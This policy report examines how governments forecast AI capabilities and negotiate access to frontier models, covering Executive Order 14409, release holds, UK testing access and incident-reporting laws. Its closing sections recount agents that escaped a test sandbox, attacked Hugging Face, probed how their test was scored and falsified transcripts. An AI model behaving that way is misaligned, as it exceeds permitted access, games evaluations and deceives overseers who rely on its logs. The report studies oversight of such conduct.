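Officials who know how earlier models scored can estimate a new model's performance by plotting those scores by date and extending the line. This requires no access to the new model, but it works only while the pace of progress holds steady. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Extending the earlier line would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed.

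Forecasts also depend on which trend an analyst extends. METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The capability scores of OpenAI's models did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. An analyst could therefore forecast a sharp acceleration from the loss trend or a fairly steady climb from the capability scores.

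Outside estimates have a further error because they can include only the models a developer has released. Anthropic's December figures show the size of this error for its own models. On the company's own index, its best released model rose from 169.9 in June 2026 (Fable 5) to 179.4 in November (Fable 5.2), or about 1.9 points a month. An outsider who extended that line would have expected a score of 186.3 in about March 2027. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic already had a model with that score in November. In September its best internal model had scored 181.8, more than the model it released two months later.

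So outsiders were more than three months behind on a company that has since published its figures. They have no comparable figures for most other developers, and a secret state programme would not publish any. Even a perfect forecast of an index score would leave officials unsure about specific dangers.

### Forecasting when a capability will spread

Officials who can't test a closed model can still estimate when anyone will be able to download a similar one, using the lag between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each major open-weight model's score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because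 no better open model had appeared.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capabilities since January 2026 at four months. UK AISI found that two Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking. That lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry compared models on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October.

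| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, trailed further in general ability than in hacking. The larger gap in hacking that Raschka's and Barry's results suggest must therefore have other causes, including that the two used different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's comparison, and Moonshot had deliberately curbed its hacking ability, so its high general score is weak evidence of how it would rank on a cyber index.

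The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software, with 84.5% against 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. An index based on the first kind of test would show almost no lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different periods by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. Once every leading model scores well on an old test, that test no longer shows the gap between them.

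Officials also have to decide which closed models to measure the lag against. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model on 7 April 2026 but did not release a public version, Fable 5, until 9 June. The lag behind Mythos is therefore two months longer if they count from the announcement rather than the public release. Raschka acknowledges that the lag would be longer still if measured against models that developers keep in-house.

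Despite these problems, a lag estimate would have been useful for forecasting when open models would match Mythos. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026) cited the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trailed closed ones by six to nine months, and predicted an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. Counted from April, Lambert's range runs from October 2026 to January 2027. By October, Barry had placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of March or April. Its ExploitBench score was also close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI may have set up the test differently. The prediction was roughly right for this kind of hacking, and if anything allowed slightly too much time.

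For planning, the range of past lags is safer to use than the average. The five releases for which Raschka gives a lag at launch were 64 to 175 days behind, with a mean of 107. If the same range holds for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, an open model will match its general ability between January and May 2027. A government that needs to repair its hospitals' software before that happens should plan for January.

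The Stimson Center argues that restricting access achieves little because others soon catch up, and that governments should spend the money on security instead. That seems too strong. A few months' delay may give defenders the time they need to fix the worst flaws, and the Stimson Center itself acknowledges that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its argument is much more convincing against restrictions that have no end date or during which nobody fixes the flaws.

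### Judging Mythos from abroad

Most governments outside the United States had to judge Mythos without being able to test it. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists only American organisations as launch partners, and JPMorgan Chase is the only bank among them. Foreign financial supervisors could not run the model, and neither could most of the banks they oversaw. In late April the White House opposed a plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120, because it was worried about misuse and thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing down the federal government's own work.

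Foreign officials could still examine some of the flaws Mythos found, such as the old ones in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, because both operating systems publish their source code. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect the FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic had presented as a discovery of its frontier model. This is good evidence that Anthropic's example was less remarkable than it sounded, but weaker evidence about Mythos as a whole, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than searching an entire operating system for one and then building an attack.

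The British government also had its own measurements. A week before the Mythos announcement, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on how public models had performed in a simulated attack on a company's network. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 18 months the best models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. None finished it, and their attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. An official who extended this trend would have found Anthropic's claims plausible without taking the company's word for them, but could not have told how far ahead of the trend Mythos was.

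Experts disagreed about how much to discount the announcement. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, note that developers need huge investments and have mixed their product releases with warnings about the products' dangers, but they still think frontier models are making sophisticated attacks much cheaper. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but said the people panicking about its implications were right. A company can exaggerate a real danger, and CAISI's later ExploitBench results are consistent with this, since Mythos Preview clearly led but GPT-5.5 was not far behind.

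On 22 June leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. The warning was about AI models in general, so it did not depend on whether Anthropic had described Mythos accurately. But the five governments did not all have the same evidence. American agencies had used Mythos on their own systems, and AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so the joint warning may rest on evidence from only two of the countries.

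The American shutdown ten days earlier had given allied governments a second reason to worry, because some of their agencies and companies lost access without notice to models they were using. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing power with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They also recommend basic security work, which a government can start without knowing how capable Mythos is. In the AI-assisted campaigns they reviewed, attackers got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

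## Agreeing on access before a model is released

Officials could avoid much of this guesswork if developers gave them access to models before release. In mid-2026 no US federal law required this, so agencies relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Britain relied on similar agreements, and in September 2026 its testers found that the White House could interrupt those agreements.

### The testing agreements

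In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Access after release is useful because developers keep changing their safeguards, and testers may want to check the version the public is using.

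The briefing points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about tests or their results, and that they left out the other frontier developers. CAISI partly fixed the second weakness in May 2026 by extending the arrangement to Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older deals, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

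Leading developers have likewise let Britain's AISI test models before release, but only voluntarily, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

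A promise of access can mean very different things. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its hacking safeguards disabled, which is about as much access as a tester can ask for without the weights. But it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Officials negotiating access therefore need to settle which version of the model they will get, for how many days, and with how much computing power. They should also agree with the company on whether it can read their test questions, since these may reveal what the government fears.

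The company also has secrets to protect, such as how it trained the model and how to defeat the filters. Confidentiality terms bind the testers but don't prevent theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems become targets if they collect sensitive details about many models, along with data on cyber threats.

### Executive Order 14409

In early May 2026 the administration was discussing whether the government should review models before release, and Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* suggested that the review might be compulsory. President Trump chose a voluntary process. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the process has five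 steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good AI models are at hacking. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
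3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.
5. The developer releases the model. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

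Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the benchmark and the framework for steps 2 to 4. He put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and holds the existing testing agreements.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a company gives the government access to a model on 1 October, then releases it to partners on 31 October and to the public on 30 November. The government then has the model 60 days before the public, and the partners have it 30 days before.

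The government needs this time to fix software flaws as well as for testing. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. He also told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

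This scheme works poorly for a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The developer can still ask whether the model passes the threshold, but without a planned release there is no deadline for offering access. This is a serious omission, because companies' best internal models can be months ahead of the ones they sell. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, and no customers were involved.

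The promise not to require licences also covers only powers that might come from that section of the order. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws and says that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to demand a licence for two of Anthropic's models. The order did not prevent this demand, whether or not it was lawful.

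On 5 June Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which concerns the government's own use of AI. It directs security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to national security staff, and to make sure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also tells several agencies, including the NSA, to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology, which could involve joint testing. The NSA therefore both decides which models are dangerous enough to cover and is a likely customer for them. This gives it good reason to learn what the models can do, but also an interest in getting them early and keeping them from others.

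### The hold on GPT-5.6

On 25 June, five weeks before the framework was due, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted the company to release it at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

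OpenAI agreed to limit the release. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who told CNN that the company and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. An official had earlier justified acting against Anthropic alone by saying that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Limiting GPT-5.6 once it was considered comparable was at least consistent with that reasoning.

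It is harder to say whether OpenAI had a choice. Its executives said at a briefing the next day that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* concludes that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed "all that voluntary". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's two best models had become unavailable to all customers after a disagreement with the same administration, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused, even without a threat.

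OpenAI was still holding back its model in early July, when Anthropic's models were back online. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that OpenAI was having daily technical discussions with the government about the release, but could not see what Anthropic and the White House had discussed. Not having that information probably wasted time. A US official said that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes to its safeguards as inadequate and asked for more. With a written standard, OpenAI could have learned from Anthropic's experience what would satisfy the agencies.

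The government was also taking a larger part in choosing who got new models. OpenAI had previously picked its own early users through its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic through Project Glasswing. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have access. But an official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*.

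Both descriptions can be accurate if companies formally make the decision but are afraid to make one that officials oppose. Officials have good reasons to want a say. They may know that a proposed partner has ties to a hostile state, as they suspected of the South Korean company that Anthropic had let use Mythos. But early access is valuable, because a bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can fix its software first. A bank left off the list can't easily find out why. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose the partners with the most important systems or the ones with the best connections.

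The delay worried investors too. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called it "hugely bearish" for AI companies, since the government might now delay their most valuable products. Others welcomed official involvement. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) found that investors and executives wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access.

### A framework nobody could read

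On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished. The benchmark and the threshold were classified, as the order required. The framework was not classified, but the White House did not publish it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A White House official gave no immediate details about what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News found that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

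*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three anonymous sources, that the White House's planned review would cover the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight ones. The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models.

There is a reasonable case for exempting open models from review before release. They are less capable, so fewer of them should pass the threshold. Chinese developers make many of the best ones and are unlikely to volunteer for a review by the NSA, so an American review would mostly delay American open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government can test it without permission.

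But by then it's too late to do much about the result, because people already have copies of the model. A developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model after release, so a review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. The exemption looks safe only while open models stay below the threshold, and AISI estimates that they are just four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. An open model might pass a fixed threshold within months of the first closed one, and nobody in government would have seen it before release unless its developer chose to share it.

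TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was also unclear how the government would enforce the process. After the summer's events, companies could hardly assume there would be no enforcement, although a voluntary framework should in principle have nothing to enforce. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that members of Congress were already complaining about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

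The administration kept to the voluntary approach. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this accord as voluntary too.

### Should developers have to take part?

The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways dangerous models could escape review under the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

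The first gap is a problem with any voluntary scheme. A developer whose own tests went badly has the strongest reason not to show the model to the government. A company that declines also avoids closer questioning about the model's design, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards, and it may get to market sooner.

Supporters of voluntary terms can reply that a law can make a company hand over a model but can't easily make its engineers helpful. Testers need to know which tools and prompts work best, and they get better answers from engineers who don't see them as prosecutors. A company may also share an embarrassing result more readily with an agency that can't fine it for doing so. Voluntary terms are also quicker to set up: Trump's agencies finished their framework in two months, whereas a bill could take years and might require tests that were out of date when it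 passed.

These are good arguments for keeping testers separate from regulators, but weaker ones against any legal duty, because the GPT-5.6 hold had several disadvantages of a licensing system without its protections. OpenAI could not release its model freely, and it had no published standard to meet and no deadline for officials to answer. A law could limit the government as well as the company. It might require developers to hand over models above a certain level and let them release after 30 days unless officials gave written reasons for a delay. The agencies could still update the tests themselves.

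One bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Another proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Neither was law when the Congressional Research Service described them in July.

### What should stay secret

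Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them. The questions might also show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the NSA worries about, or include security flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

Whether to keep the threshold secret is a harder question. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it and avoid the review, but developers can't plan their releases without knowing it. The order reduces this problem by letting companies ask about a model during development and letting agencies share their assessments. Outsiders can't use these channels. In June, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had tested all companies' models against the same standard, which is very hard for the public to check if the threshold is classified. Officials could tell cleared members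 of Congress, but those members could not then explain the answer to anyone else.

None of this justifies keeping the procedure secret. It does not help a hacker to know who may apply, how long officials have to answer, how they choose partners or how a company can object. The White House had not even classified the framework. Publishing it might have brought the administration criticism, or demands from companies for the same treatment as their competitors, but either would have been useful.

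### Length and scope of the review

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. The American figure of 30 days is about as long, but it is a maximum.

How much testers can learn in that time depends partly on how many attempts they can make. Suppose they can run ten attempts a day at a difficult attack, and the model fails every time. The table gives the highest success rate that they could not rule out at 95% confidence, assuming that the attempts are independent:

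| Length of review | Attempts | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 50 | 6% |
| 20 days | 200 | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 300 | 1% |

More computing power would let testers make the 300 attempts in a weekend, but it wouldn't similarly speed up the experts who have to read the results, notice that the model got stuck for a silly reason, build a better tool and try again. Agencies short of such experts might use approved outside assessors, but a longer review would help too. However, every extra week also keeps a useful model from people who would use it to repair software, while competitors abroad carry on. A fixed short review that officials can extend when they find something specific would probably be better than a long one for every model.

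The order covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a shift towards security threats like cyberattacks and away from the concerns of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had rescinded. Those concerns included aligning AI with human values.

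Starting with hacking made sense because the NSA has the expertise, computers can score many of the tests, and Mythos had made the problem urgent. Biological tests are slower and need different experts. But when the GAO tested four chatbots that spring, investigators got information useful for an attack from all four. One of the GAO's two scenarios was an attack meant to cause mass casualties. CAISI can still look for such dangers under its own agreements, but it would be simpler if a model could also qualify for the 30-day review on biological or chemical grounds, with a different agency making the decision.

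### The White House asks Britain to wait

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The White House and the two companies did not comment publicly.

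The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in the GPT-5.6 hold. The senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. When it announced the model earlier that month, the company said that only a set of US organisations could use it and that it was working with the government to include more partners at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the reported request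 as the second blow to AISI in a month.

AISI could presumably still test a publicly released model as a customer, but it stood to lose the chance to find problems before release and access to a version without safeguards. It had neither an early version of Mythos 5.1 nor a public one.

If a new model can find flaws in government computers within hours, as the first Mythos did, it is sensible for the United States to fix those flaws before many people have the model. The order's 30-day window exists partly for this purpose, and AISI could easily count as one of the "other trusted partners" who get access afterwards. But AISI is a small group of government testers who already handle such models, so giving it access adds much less risk than giving dozens of companies access. It might also find a jailbreak that the Americans missed, which would protect American systems too. Britain also has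 its own hospitals and banks to secure, and if it has to wait until the United States has finished, its defenders will start weeks later against the same attackers.

The request also fits badly with the two institutes' 2024 promise to share access to models, though that promise evidently did not prevent it. CAISI and AISI had tested Kimi K3 together only two months before, so their working relationship seemed good, but the request came from the White House.

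On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Trump's administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic again made no immediate comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. By 1 December AISI was publishing results for two new OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so it clearly had useful access again.

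The interruption was short and may have done little harm. But AISI had not broken any agreement, and nobody had complained publicly about its work. It lost access because a third party asked the companies to stop, and regained it because a minister changed that party's mind. Butcher calls the original decision an order and Politico's sources called it a request, but the difference hardly mattered to AISI because Anthropic complied.

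A government that relies on foreign developers therefore needs an understanding with their home government as well as with the companies. Britain could ask for both countries' institutes to receive new models on the same day, or for any American head start to be limited to, say, one week. The United States could still break such a promise, but it would have to do so openly. The British Parliament can't solve the problem alone. It could require companies to submit models to AISI before selling them in Britain, but a company facing conflicting demands from the British and American governments might sell the model elsewhere instead.

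## Requiring developers to disclose incidents and answer questions

Britain's AISI could lose its early access to American models in September 2026 because developers had always granted it voluntarily. Officials need a legal power to demand information from a developer that doesn't want to give it. The EU and California now have such powers, and New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. The US federal government had a reporting rule for about a year, then dropped it.

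### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of such models |
| What | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
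| How fast | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

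A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California.

The EU also has the widest powers to question developers. Its rules cover dangers such as loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents by a set date without waiting for an incident, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model through an API or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that the office may also question company staff. The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines,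 which includes rules for protecting confidential information, took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice adds deadlines for companies that signed it. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harms. The first report can be incomplete, because the company must send updates until the case is closed.

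California's reporting requirement is much narrower. Developers must report mainly incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Large developers must separately send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but kept its shorter deadline.

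Congress doesn't appear to have overridden either state law as of early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal a state statute.

### The federal rule that lapsed

In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He used it to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it was protecting the weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. Wilfully refusing to provide information under the act is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

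The first reports were due in January 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed making them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Under this duty, officials would have received test results while a company was still developing a model, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and even for a model the company never meant to sell. The state laws require less disclosure about such models, and Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to volunteer information. But Biden's rule had a weak legal basis. Critics argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies, not to regulate software. A new statute would be harder for a later president to cancel and for a company to challenge.

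### Employees who come forward

Officials can also learn about an incident from a company's staff. The Commission has set up confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its response. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw something alarming might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. This is a serious gap because a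 dangerous act by a model may not break any law.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 about its agents' break-in the month before.

| Date | What people knew or disclosed |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and decide not to stop the test |
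| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system. It makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
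| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI discloses the warnings from May and June |

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The FBI already knew about the attack by the time OpenAI noticed it, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

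Once OpenAI made the connection, it disclosed the incident quickly, telling the victim the same day and the public the next. But it had missed or played down earlier warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

A 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. Had the 15 days started when the team saw agents on the internet in May, a report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the break-in. Counted from the June alert, it would have been due on 12 July, during the attack, or on 30 June under New York's 72-hour limit. The due date here therefore depends far more on which event counts as "discovery" than on whether a state allows three days or 15.

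However, none of these early events was clearly reportable. KQED concluded that California's law did not even require a report on the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the statute excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to argument, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, and investigators later found that some agents had falsified records of their actions. A regulator could argue that this was deception outside the test's purpose, but would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

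It is less clear when OpenAI told the authorities. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. But an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a European Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before going public. Benifei and the official could both be right if the Commission did not tell Parliament.

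OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The original description may have been loose wording in a hurried statement, but the difference matters legally because some duties apply only to models on the market.

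### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research check part of its account of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first described models looking for the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They also concluded that the agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

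They also found falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' transcripts. All the cases they saw were small experiments that were easy to spot. But a regulator who demands logs after an incident can no longer assume they are accurate, even if the company hands them over unaltered.

Extending the visit gave the investigators access to far more transcripts. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and expanded the set to about 1,300.

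But they did not investigate who at OpenAI knew what and when, because the agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own handling of the incident. The account of what staff saw in May and why nobody stopped the test in June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. That account is embarrassing to the company, which is a reason to believe it, but it may be incomplete.

The investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill in another way. They acknowledged knowing that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and for a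 law requiring such access after severe incidents. Required access is the right model for questions that a company would rather exclude. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What Brussels and the states did next

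The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the two companies' agents had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*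 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer puts a model on the market. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased prototype. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, so the Commission could argue that the duty applies through that model if OpenAI had already released it in the EU. People familiar with the case also told Bloomberg that the break-in could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

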